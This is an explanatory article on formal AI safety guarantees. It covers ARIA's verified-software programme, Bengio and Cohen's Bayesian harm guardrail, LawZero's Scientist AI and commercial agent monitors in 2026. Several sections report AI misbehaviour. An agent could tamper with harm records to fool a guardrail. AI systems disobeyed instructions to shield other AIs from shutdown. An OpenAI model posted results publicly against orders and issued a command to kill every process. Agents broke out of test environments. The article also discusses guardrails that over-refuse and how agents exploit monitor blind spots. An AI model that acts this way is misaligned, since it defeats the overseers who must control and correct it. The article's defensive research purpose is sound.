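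A proof can take the form of a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence guarantees the property in question. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from rest and shrinks as the system runs. Suppose the controller of the water tank always moves the level halfway back to 5, so that u = (5 − x)/2, while rain and leaks still shift it by up to 1 either way. Let V be the distance of the level from 5. After each step the new distance V′ obeys

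V′ ≤ V/2 + 1

The tank is safe as long as V is no more than 5. If V is at most 5 now, it is at most 3.5 after the next step, so the level stays between 0 and 10 however long the controller runs. The checker has to confirm only one inequality to guarantee this, whereas the gatekeeper that looked only one step ahead could not guarantee it.

The certificate also shows how wrong the world model can be before the guarantee fails. The storm that overflowed the tank moved the level by 2, which here would give V′ ≤ 4.5, so the tank would hold. A storm that moved the level by more than 2.5 could still cause a flood.

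Nobody can write V by hand for a national power grid controlled by a neural network. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as V, and Ammann wants the toolkit to treat these neural certificates as a basic kind of object. The checker must still confirm the inequality for every state the model allows. This is much more work than in the tank example, though she expects it to take far less work than finding the certificate. A failed check can produce a counterexample, which the agents use in their next attempt.

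Because AI writes the proofs, people have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants tools that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases, so that a small team can audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents. ARIA also funds social scientists and philosophers to study whose preferences a specification should reflect.

### Cybersecurity first

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, argues that attackers have an advantage only because of how people write software today. An attacker needs just one entrance that the defender has failed to secure. But an attack that consists only of data sent to a machine works by putting the code into a state its designers didn't intend. If a proof shows that the code can't reach any such state, this kind of attack can't succeed.

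DARPA, the American military research agency, tested the idea between 2012 and 2017. Its HACMS programme built formally verified flight-control software, some of it for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. The obstacle has been the labour that verification takes. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify. ARIA is betting that AI can reduce this labour.

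ARIA's argument excludes phishing, stolen or tampered components, badly configured systems and physical leaks from hardware, and ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. The specification can also be incomplete. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an appeal for applicants, Ammann praises a team that used AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That theorem alone doesn't cover a malformed file that no compressor produced, which an attacker might send. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

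As a safeguard, ARIA has people attack the results. "Blue teams" build and verify a component for six weeks. An independent "red team", which can watch their work throughout, then spends a week trying to break it. In the eighth week, the blue teams study the red team's report and choose a harder target. A successful attack on proved code should expose a gap in the specification or in the assumptions about the hardware. But one week is short, and as with any test, finding no flaws is only limited evidence that there are none.

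### Results so far

ARIA planned to spend £20m on three to six blue teams and one red team, and has since announced eight projects with £22m in funding. Their targets range from the code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents. The containment work is now the closest to the programme's original purpose, because a boundary proved to hold around an agent limits what the agent can reach, regardless of its goals.

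Under the call, the first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, so an eight-week cycle that began on time would have ended in late October. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for a further round, listed 30 November as the date new applicants would be told the outcome. ARIA has not said on its programme page whether any team has finished a verified component or how well the red team did.

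The older parts of the programme have produced research and groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the theory area lists 22 projects, seven of them closed. Together they should produce a definition of the new languages about as long as a dissertation. Among the first application teams, researchers at the University of Oxford (2025) set out to measure the safety of AI that manages business processes, using software that calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. Another team, the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now developing products with industrial partners.

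In 2024, Dalrymple set production use as the test for the programme's applications. ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper in production on a power grid, in a clinical trial or in a phone network. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann has left open whether to hold another funding round that year for applications beyond cybersecurity.

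## A guardrail that blocks actions on cautious estimates of harm

A gatekeeper's proof about a fixed world model is worth little if the model is wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that nobody knows which model is right. Their guardrail weighs candidate models, which they call theories, against the evidence, and blocks an action if a plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. The guardrail needs no proof about the individual action, and the paper's theorems concern how far the estimate of harm can be trusted. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wants this check to run whenever the agent proposes an action, in addition to tests before release.

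### A committee of wise advisers

Bengio and his co-authors imagine a committee of wise advisers. Each has a theory of the world that fits the available data equally well, and one of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each adviser estimates the probability that it will cause harm. If the committee averages these estimates, the other advisers can outweigh the one who is right. If it always uses the highest estimate, it never underestimates the true probability, because the correct adviser's estimate is among those it considered.

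The theory that predicts the most harm may be implausible, so the guardrail also has to account for how plausible each theory is. It uses each theory's posterior probability, which is its probability given the evidence. This is proportional to the theory's prior probability (its probability before any evidence) multiplied by the probability the theory gave to the observed data.

Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder on a company's server to free some space, and the guardrail blocks any action with a probability of harm above 0.05.

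| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder holds temporary files | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Some staff keep their work in it | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| It holds the only backups | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, about 0.017, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion. The cautious rule instead uses the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product. Here that is the backup theory, which gives 0.6, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

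The rule does not block an action just because one theory predicts harm. If the backup theory had a posterior of 0.001, its product would be 0.0006, and the rule would pick the theory about staff files instead. That theory's harm estimate of 0.05 is not above the limit, so the deletion would go ahead.

### Enough independent data

The simplest theorem in the paper covers observations that are independent of one another and come from a source that never changes. Write τ* for the true theory and τ̃ for the theory that the cautious rule picks. Once there is enough data,

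P(harm | τ*) ≤ P(harm | τ̃)

so an action that passes under τ̃ is at least as safe in reality. The true theory must be on the list with a prior weight above zero, the theories must be countable and all different, and the guardrail must be able to compute the posteriors.

Under these conditions the posterior of the true theory tends towards 1, so from some point on it is always the most probable theory. The theory that the rule picks has a product of posterior and probability of harm at least as large as the true theory's. Its posterior is no larger than the true theory's, so its probability of harm must be at least as large.

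The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and before that point a higher risk under the leading theory can make the rule allow an action it would otherwise block. Suppose that deleting the folder has a 0.02 probability of harm even if it holds only temporary files, instead of the 0.001 in the table. That theory's product rises to 0.018, which is now the largest, so the rule compares 0.02 with the limit and allows the deletion. If the folder does hold the backups, the probability of harm is still 0.6. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only once the true theory is the most probable one, but the guardrail's operator has no way to tell whether that has happened.

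### Data that depend on the agent's actions

An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The posterior probability of the true theory may therefore not approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. Bengio and colleagues show that the inverse of this posterior, 1/P(τ* | data), never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most one in ten. If the true theory starts with a prior weight of 0.01, there is at least a 90% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.001.

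This gives a bound that holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability that the designer accepts:

P(harm | τ*) ≤ (largest product) / (δ × prior weight of τ*)

For the folder, with δ = 0.1 and a prior weight of 0.01, the bound is 0.012 / 0.001 = 12. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative.

The paper's tighter version drops the division. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own posterior. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns is an upper bound on the true probability.

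In the example, the three theories make up 100%, 8.2% and 2% of their running totals. With α just under 0.001, all three are kept, the bound is 0.6 and the guardrail blocks the deletion. With α = 0.05, the backup theory is dropped, the bound falls to 0.05 and the guardrail allows the deletion. But to keep the 90% guarantee at that setting, the true theory would need a prior weight above 0.5, which is more than all the other theories combined, before any data is seen.

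### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, visible to the agent, that are either on or off. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally probable at the start. The agent prefers arms that it expects to pay well and learns from each payout. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but ends early if a payout exceeds a threshold and the machine explodes. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the average payout of the best arm so that profit and safety would conflict.

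The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several limits on the probability of harm. The first had access to the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have. The second used the average over all theories, the third used the independent-data rule, and the fourth used the tighter rule with α.

The cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions when the limit was low enough. When the limit was 0.1, explosions were common even though the guardrail's probabilities were exactly right. If every pull has a 0.1 chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is about 93%. Limits on single actions therefore need to be far lower than the overall risk that people would accept.

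With α close to 0, the tighter rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The independent-data rule, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as conservative as the tighter rule with a low α.

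The results fit the theorem but are discouraging for practical use. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires α below about 0.0001, and in that range the guardrail blocks nearly every action. At larger values of α, the rule still overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for actions that were not very dangerous. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

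### When the true theory is not on the list

The bounds fail if the prior gives no weight to the true theory. In an example from the paper's appendix, a system observes flips of a fair coin but considers only two theories, that the coin favors heads or that it favors tails by the same margin. The evidence swings back and forth forever, and at times the system becomes almost certain of one false theory, then of the other.

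*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on an online forum, argues that this makes the guarantee circular, because checking whether the list contains an adequate theory of the world is the safety problem that the bound was supposed to address. There is a partial remedy when the data are independent, because the posterior then settles on the theories closest to the truth. But the theory that best predicts past data can still be wrong about harm.

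A better reply is to make the list of theories enormous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, allow any theory that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code, and argue that this covers every known scientific model. The predictor they describe is part of LawZero's Scientist AI and is meant to supply a guardrail with probabilities. The true theory is much more plausibly on such a list, but its prior weight becomes tiny.

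A common choice of prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that takes 100 bits, about twelve characters of ordinary text, would have a weight of roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a 90% guarantee would need α below a tenth of that. The guardrail would then have to consider almost any theory until the evidence against it was overwhelming. That can happen quickly, since a rival that gives each observation half the probability the true theory does would drop out after a little over 100 observations. But past data provide no evidence against a theory that matches the true one on everything observed so far and predicts disaster only from an action nobody has tried.

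### The cost of overcaution

Theories of that last kind are why Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first among their open problems. If the guardrail refuses most useful actions, users will be tempted to raise its limit or switch it off. For agents that write programs, Franco and Gershenson's theorem rules out eliminating overcaution entirely.

The 2024 paper suggests using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves theorems about a version of this idea, but builds the caution into the agent instead of a separate guardrail. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −L, a huge loss. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. When its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted person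 or AI takes over until that expectation recovers.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these takeovers has a fixed ceiling, however long the agent runs. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from it. The share of time spent this way shrinks towards zero, but slowly. On the schedule in their theorem, an agent that looks about ten steps ahead would still spend nearly a fifth of its time under a mentor at its millionth step. If L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that has a short description, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, unless a mentor has caused it first.

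This limits how often the agent needs help, but it doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. If a harmless result is beyond the mentor's ability, the agent may never reach it, a serious drawback for anyone who wants AI to do what people can't. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and the proof still requires the true environment to be on the agent's list. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

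Better estimates of harm would also reduce overcaution. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an AI chooses actions by their usefulness minus a penalty, which is a warning signal from an overseer multiplied by a number λ. The paper relates the λ needed for safety to the weakest signal the overseer gives for any harmful action. If the overseer gives only a weak signal for one kind of harm, λ has to be large, and harmless actions that trigger a mild warning also get a large penalty.

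A guardrail can also make its refusals less disruptive. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail briefly explains why it blocked an action, and the agent then proposes another. For example, an agent that may not delete the folder could propose moving it to another disk.

### Tampering with the record of harm

The guardrail learns about harm from records that an agent might tamper with. While the records are accurate, a theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when harm is recorded make the same predictions, so data from that period cannot separate them. If an agent then deletes the backups and the log entry showing the deletion, the data will favour the theory about records, which treats the deletion as harmless.

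Bengio and colleagues found a partial defence. If α is small enough, the cautious set very probably contains both theories as long as the records have never failed. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering itself as harm, which requires someone to have defined harm that way. A successful attempt weakens the protection, because the false record lowers the posterior probability of the true theory, perhaps dramatically.

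### Defining harm and allowing for error

The 2024 paper treats harm as any event that either happens or doesn't, and the developer need not write it as a formula. A rule in ordinary language can mean different things under different theories, so an ambiguous rule makes the guardrail more careful. Turning such a rule into something with a probability remained an open problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues still leave the choice of harmful event to the designers. They concede that a definition able to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably be enough to solve the alignment problem, that of making AI do what people want.

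Computing exact posteriors is feasible for 1,024 theories but not for every theory someone could write down. The 2024 paper suggests training neural networks to estimate the posteriors and to search for cautious theories while the agent runs. It also suggests reasoning from partial theories, much as people do when they imagine what could go wrong. Bengio notes that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the true posteriors, so the guardrail could become safer as AI becomes more powerful. More computing power would not, however, correct a posterior that is wrong because relevant evidence is missing.

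The 2026 follow-up handles calculation errors with a margin. If the limit is 0.05 and the estimate is probably within 0.01 of the true posterior probability, the guardrail should block any action whose estimated probability of harm is 0.04 or more. This works for ordinary mistakes, but it is much less reassuring if the agent has learned to look for the rare cases in which the estimate is badly wrong. The guarantees given by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues do not cover such adversarial queries.

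They also change the rule so that the guardrail estimates the average probability of harm over all theories, instead of searching for the most worrying plausible theory, and compares acting with doing nothing. In the folder example, suppose that leaving the folder alone carries a harm probability of 0.001. Deleting it, at an average of 0.017, multiplies the odds of harm by about 17, so a designer who tolerated at most a tenfold increase in the odds would block it. This rule is easier to compute and can still be strict, but it loses the guarantee that came from considering the most pessimistic plausible theory. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a self-driving car in traffic.

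The problem behind the 93% figure in the slot machine example also remains, because many actions that each stay within the limit can add up to a large risk. The 2026 paper assumes that the total risk stays acceptable or that someone checks it for the particular system. It suggests giving the agent a risk budget to use up across its actions, but leaves more flexible ways of doing this to future work.

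## LawZero's Scientist AI

A guardrail that relies on estimates of harm needs an AI to make those estimates, and that AI must have no reason of its own to call a harmful action safe. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would pursue no goals. It would generate theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It could act as a guardrail for agents and help scientists with their research. They also wanted it to help researchers work out how to build superintelligent AI safely, a job they thought especially dangerous to give to agents.

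They blame the risks of today's AI on how companies train it. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and humans want to survive and sometimes deceive one another. Developers then reward the model for answers that people like or for reaching a goal, and almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gains resources. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Rewards don't easily explain this, he said, because the protector gains nothing obvious, but people do protect others like themselves. He took this as a sign that imitation causes much of the problem.

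Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. The non-profit grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had also founded. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) gives its launch funding as $40 million from philanthropists, about US$30 million if the figure is in Canadian dollars. The 2025 paper contained no equations, but in the summer of 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the design of the predictor and a formal argument for its safety.

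### Separating claims from facts

LawZero would first rewrite each source in the training data as a statement that is certainly true. An ordinary language model learns by predicting the next word, whether a page says the Earth is flat or round. Under LawZero's design, a claim from the Flat Earth Society becomes a record that the society made it, with the source, place and date attached. The record is true even though the claim is false. Even "Hello!" can become a record that a certain person said it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call these records communication acts.

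A much smaller set of statements goes in as fact, in a visibly different form. It includes direct measurements, theorems with proofs, and the output of programs that somebody has run. Bengio considers programs the most important source, because nobody can dispute what a program printed. A sentence whose status is unclear counts as a claim. So far these are requirements for the conversion, and the 2026 paper does not give a finished algorithm for it.

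These verified facts, which may be unrelated to the questions people care about, are meant to teach the network a way of expressing facts. People can then use the same form to ask about psychology or politics, where verified facts are scarce. Nobody knows yet whether the network will interpret the form the same way in politics as in mathematics. If it does not, Bengio expects it to give uncertain answers, which would make a guardrail refuse too much. Worse, the network might learn that, outside science, "X is true" means roughly "respected sources assert X", and then be confidently wrong whenever those sources are wrong. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues list successful transfer among the assumptions that experiments still have to test.

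### Explaining why people said something

A component called the Explainer then proposes statements that might explain each of these records, and the predictor gives each statement a probability. Statisticians call such statements latent variables because nobody has observed whether they are true. If the record is that somebody claimed X, the proposed statements must include "X is true".

In the example of the agent that wants to delete a folder on a company's server, an engineer has written that the folder holds only temporary files. Suppose the probability that this is true was 0.5 before the message, and that the engineer would write it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The message raises the probability to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

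Next, a listing of the folder, which counts as a direct measurement, shows a large database file. If such a listing is 50 times more likely when the folder holds more than temporary files, the odds that the engineer was right fall from 4:1 to 4:50, a probability of about 0.07. The best explanation of the message is now that the engineer made a mistake. If ten colleagues repeat the claim, the probability should hardly change, since they probably heard it from the engineer.

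The predictor estimates harm by averaging over the possible explanations. If deleting the folder does harm with probability 0.6 when it contains a real database, and almost never otherwise, the estimate is about 0.93 × 0.6 = 0.56. The system can show the statements it used along with the estimate, so an auditor can see that the estimate depended on the listing. The network can also answer immediately without the Explainer, but such answers are more likely to contradict one another or to fail on unfamiliar questions.

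Bengio expects explanations in terms of facts to win over explanations in terms of what people tend to say, because they predict better. One fact about the folder can account for the listing, a slow backup and a colleague's complaint, while the other kind of explanation needs a separate assumption for each speaker. He also argued that today's models repeat falsehoods that are common enough in their data. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that they mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed and gave the better example of prejudices that most people share, which the models reproduce.

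### Training only on the past

Researchers had long considered an AI that only answers questions, called an oracle, but found that rewarding it for accurate predictions about the future gives it an incentive to make the future easier to predict. It might lie to get more computing power or, in Bengio's extreme example, benefit from people killing one another, because a world without people is simpler.

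LawZero would remove this incentive by training the predictor on a fixed set of past data and scoring it only on how well it explains that data. The training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world, a property that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call consequence invariance, but the predictor can still forecast those effects. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.

The rule against selecting on consequences would be hard for a company to follow. It forbids the usual reinforcement learning and also choosing between trained versions based on how well their answers turned out after release. A company that dropped a version because its answers lost customers would break the rule, even if every step of training obeyed it. The rule does allow developers to record what happened after deployment and include it as ordinary data in a later training run.

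### Code around the predictor

The predictor only returns probabilities, and ordinary code, called the scaffold, determines how they are used. The scaffold turns a user's request into a question for the predictor. Before it releases an answer or lets an agent act, it uses the predictor to estimate the risk of harm and applies a limit, which Bengio thinks society should choose. Any pursuit of goals is supposed to happen in this code, where people can read and audit it.

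Some predictions affect what they predict. If voters trusted the system enough, whichever of two candidates it named as the next president would win, so its choice of forecast would decide the election. The scaffold's questions are therefore about what would happen if the system published a particular forecast, and each has only one correct answer. If several forecasts would come true if published, the code picks one by written criteria.

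### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

Training might still produce a bad predictor by accident. It starts from a random network and improves it in small, partly random steps, so the result is never ideal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind its own guardrail, raises the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit.

The argument concerns harms that are hard to bring about, such as those that need a long series of steps. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and an accurate predictor would block each one. The plan can succeed only if the predictor understates the harm at every step and its explanations stay consistent with one another. If each understatement were an independent accident with a probability of 0.1, the chance of all 100 happening would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

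Errors in neural networks are rarely independent, however. A network that has learned to treat anything resembling routine maintenance as harmless might pass all 100 steps of an attack that looks like maintenance, and one bad habit is much likelier than 100 separate accidents. The theorem leaves room for this by expressing the risk as a product of two unknown numbers:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

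If networks were drawn at random and sorted into bands by their score on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which the real training process can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Those values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove the inequality on the condition that training does not increase the share of dangerous networks too much. They argue, but do not prove, that both numbers are small. R should be small because few networks have so many errors that fit together. C should be small because training gets no signal about the answers' effects, so nothing should steer it toward the dangerous networks. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026)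 describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

The argument for C is more convincing, because the rule against rewarding consequences removes the most obvious cause of dangerous goals. R is harder to assess. Nobody could draw a random network that predicts as well as a frontier model, so nobody can count how many such networks are dangerous. Bengio asked in the interview, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" Very little can, mainly because such a network can't do anything, but R needs to be small even among networks that predict well.

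The guarantee also assumes that the data contain enough evidence to recognise the harm. It requires training from scratch, because an existing language model may already have absorbed human drives.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem addresses only the danger that the predictor itself acquires hidden goals. It does not cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm, or honest mistakes from too little data or computing power. It also leaves out agents built on top of the predictor, groups of interacting predictors, and training data chosen to steer the result.

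The most serious omission for a guardrail is an agent that has learned where the guardrail makes mistakes. Bengio said in the interview that "the scenario of a completely adversarial case is hopeless", because every guardrail has errors to find. As a partial remedy, he proposes that the network estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the scaffold can reject an action when the answer is unreliable. This should catch strange inputs, but an agent might still find cases where the network gives a wrong answer and rates it as reliable.

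If the theorem's assumptions hold, the guardrail is very unlikely to be secretly working towards a harmful goal of its own, though an agent could fool it. The guarantee would still be useful, because the strongest monitors available today are language models trained in much the same way as the agents they watch. Bengio compared such a monitor to a prison guard who might be corrupt.

### Whether hidden goals could still arise

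A network trained purely to predict could in principle develop an inner optimiser, an internal process with its own goal that gives good answers in training and bad ones later. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that such a process could cause the harms they consider only through a pattern of understated risks, and that the training objective penalises those errors. The Explainer makes such a pattern harder to sustain. Each statement in an explanation gets its own probability, and these must be consistent with one another, so understating a risk requires a false step somewhere in the explanation.

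But the network might also contain information that never appears in an explanation. Getting a model to report what it internally represents, instead of what a person would say, is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI partly solves this problem because people can ask about any hidden statement in plain language. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concede that this does not work for anything the network represents without words. They maintain that their theorem doesn't need a full solution, since a hidden goal would still have to produce the coordinated errors. This argument holds only if R and C are small.

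### From guardrail to agent

The standard objection to oracles is that anyone can turn one into an agent. A program lists the available actions, queries the oracle for the probability that each will achieve some goal, and takes the action with the highest probability. When Wiblin raised this objection, Bengio agreed and said he now plans to build an agent this way himself. LawZero will build the guardrail first and then an agent on the same principles.

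For every action, the agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. Suppose deleting a folder would free the needed disk space with probability 0.95 and cause harm with probability 0.56, while the probabilities for moving it to another disk would be 0.9 and 0.01. With a harm limit of 0.05, the agent would move the folder. A single network would make both estimates, and LawZero would train it so that the part choosing actions never learns to exploit areas where the part judging harm is unreliable. Bengio hopes this avoids the hopeless case in which the agent and its guardrail are opponents.

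In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors presented non-agentic AI as an alternative to the race to build agents, although they already thought it could help researchers design safer superintelligence. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this emphasis was partly a mistake in how he communicated the idea, and that the world is demanding agents. The drawback of moving to agents is that the original predictor was supposed to be safe because it had no goals, whereas an agent would pursue whatever goal its user gave it, and its safety would depend on estimating harm correctly at every step. Bengio says the same kind of mathematics gives the agent similar guarantees, but the 2026 paper does not cover agents, and LawZero describes them as current research.

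The safety mathematics cannot prevent another group from building this kind of agent without the guardrail. Bengio accepts that somebody who wants AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He therefore wants international agreements as well as technical safety. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he calls for companies to stop developing ever more capable AI.

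Wiblin also doubted that such a system would be competent, because until a year or two ago language models knew a lot but struggled to use a web page, and learning to act took much more training. Bengio would train the predictor on records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could also estimate which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, so it would not have to learn only from what others had already observed. He expects it to outperform ordinary models, because causes such as the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin asked why AI companies were not already investing in the idea if that were so. Bengio said that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition leaves the companies no attention to spare for a different method. That may be true, but it would explain their lack of interest whether or not the method is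 better.

### Whether it will arrive in time

Wiblin also objected that the work might finish too late. If fixing the worst flaws in present systems cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would remove 40 percentage points of risk, four times as much as a perfect method could remove afterwards. Bengio answered that the world can do both, and that he finds even a 1% chance of everyone dying unacceptable. He wants a plan that yields something useful whenever time runs out. LawZero would start with a rough guardrail that companies could add to their existing monitors, which would gain time to develop the agent. This is sensible, but the early version will probably not meet the theorem's conditions, so the guardrail most likely to be ready in time would lack the theorem's guarantee.

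LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. The first trains small models from scratch, with fewer than about ten billion parameters, and compares them with open-weight models of the same size trained on the same data. The second continues training a larger existing model with the Scientist AI method, to see whether deception falls during this training. The second approach is far cheaper and produces a more capable model, but it lacks the guarantee.

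LawZero needs to show in both experiments that the method preserves a model's abilities. Bengio reported an early finding that most open-weight models LawZero tested scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores might therefore not be evidence about the Scientist AI method, so LawZero needs another way to measure ability. The finding does not yet show that the method makes models more honest.

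By the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists. Standart's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*, a Bulgarian news report, names Nvidia and the Gates Foundation among LawZero's backers. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced further funding, which LawZero (2026) put at "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars. The final sum may therefore be lower, although BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that LawZero had "secured" the full amount. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing centre in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

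Bengio had said that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough to prove the concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions from companies, governments or philanthropists. According to BetaKit, LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Two governments may now provide most of its budget, which complicates its independence. Ministers from both countries described the investment as a way to strengthen their technological sovereignty, a narrower aim than protecting everyone from dangerous AI.

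As of November 2026, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. The first would be a guardrail that estimates the harm of actions proposed by AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

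## AI monitors on working agents in 2026

Companies that run agents can already choose among several monitors, systems that watch what an agent does and raise an alarm, while LawZero's guardrail is not ready yet. Most of these monitors are ordinary language models with long written instructions. Nobody has proved anything about their errors, so they offer none of the guarantees that Dalrymple, Bengio and their colleagues want.

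Some monitors check an agent's actions only after it has taken them. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the leading AI companies have separate models read transcripts of what their internal agents did, and people review whatever those models flag. This can uncover sabotage but cannot prevent it. The newer monitors can also interrupt an agent as it works.

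### OpenAI's review of whole sessions

OpenAI built an AI monitor after one of its models disobeyed instructions. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During an internal test, it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions and published them on a public code-sharing site. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made after pausing access to the model.

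Most checks on agents judge one action at a time. An agent short of disk space might switch off the nightly backup, delete the old backups an hour later, and then empty a working folder. Each step could pass as tidying up, but together they destroy the only copy of somebody's work. OpenAI's new monitor therefore checks the whole sequence for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user has set. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

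To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, but OpenAI gave no rates. The model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay, which makes the comparison less reliable. OpenAI judged every missed action low severity. One was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out.

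### Watcher and its ten-point scale

Apollo Research, known for its studies of deception in AI models, sells a monitor called Watcher that works with Claude Code and Codex. *Announcing Watcher Live* describes three stages. Fixed rules settle about 55% of actions immediately, for instance by allowing the agent to read files. A small, cheap language model examines the rest and passes the doubtful ones, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model for a final decision. By default the first model comes from OpenAI and the second from Anthropic. Apollo argues that a monitor from the same company as the agent may share the agent's blind spots.

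The models score each action from 1 to 10 for the loss of control it would cause or reveal. Installing a common software package that nobody asked for scores 3, and reading a file of passwords without needing to scores 5. Overwriting the main copy of a team's code scores 7, and leaking the company's secrets in bulk scores 10. The score reflects expected harm, so an agent can get a high score before it has done any damage. If an agent is supposed to run an experiment for several hours and takes major shortcuts in the first ten minutes, Apollo thinks the user should doubt the agent itself, not just those ten minutes of work.

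According to *Watcher*, Apollo Research's technical guide for companies, Apollo supplies default rules for its Watcher monitors, a customer's administrators can change or lock them, and developers control whatever the administrators leave open. By default, a command or edit that scores 6 or more goes to the developer, who can approve or refuse it. Administrators can also set a level at which Watcher refuses the action by itself and tells the agent why, so it can try something else. A second set of monitors reviews longer stretches of a session in the background. These cannot block anything, but they can insert a suggestion into the agent's context. Watcher can also alert the security team about a session it has flagged.

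### Nvidia's fixed rules

Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform relies much less on a model's judgement. Nvidia released it on 28 September 2026, after several AI companies had reported agents breaking out of test environments. Nvidia (2026) compares the platform to a web browser, which isolates each page instead of trusting whoever wrote it.

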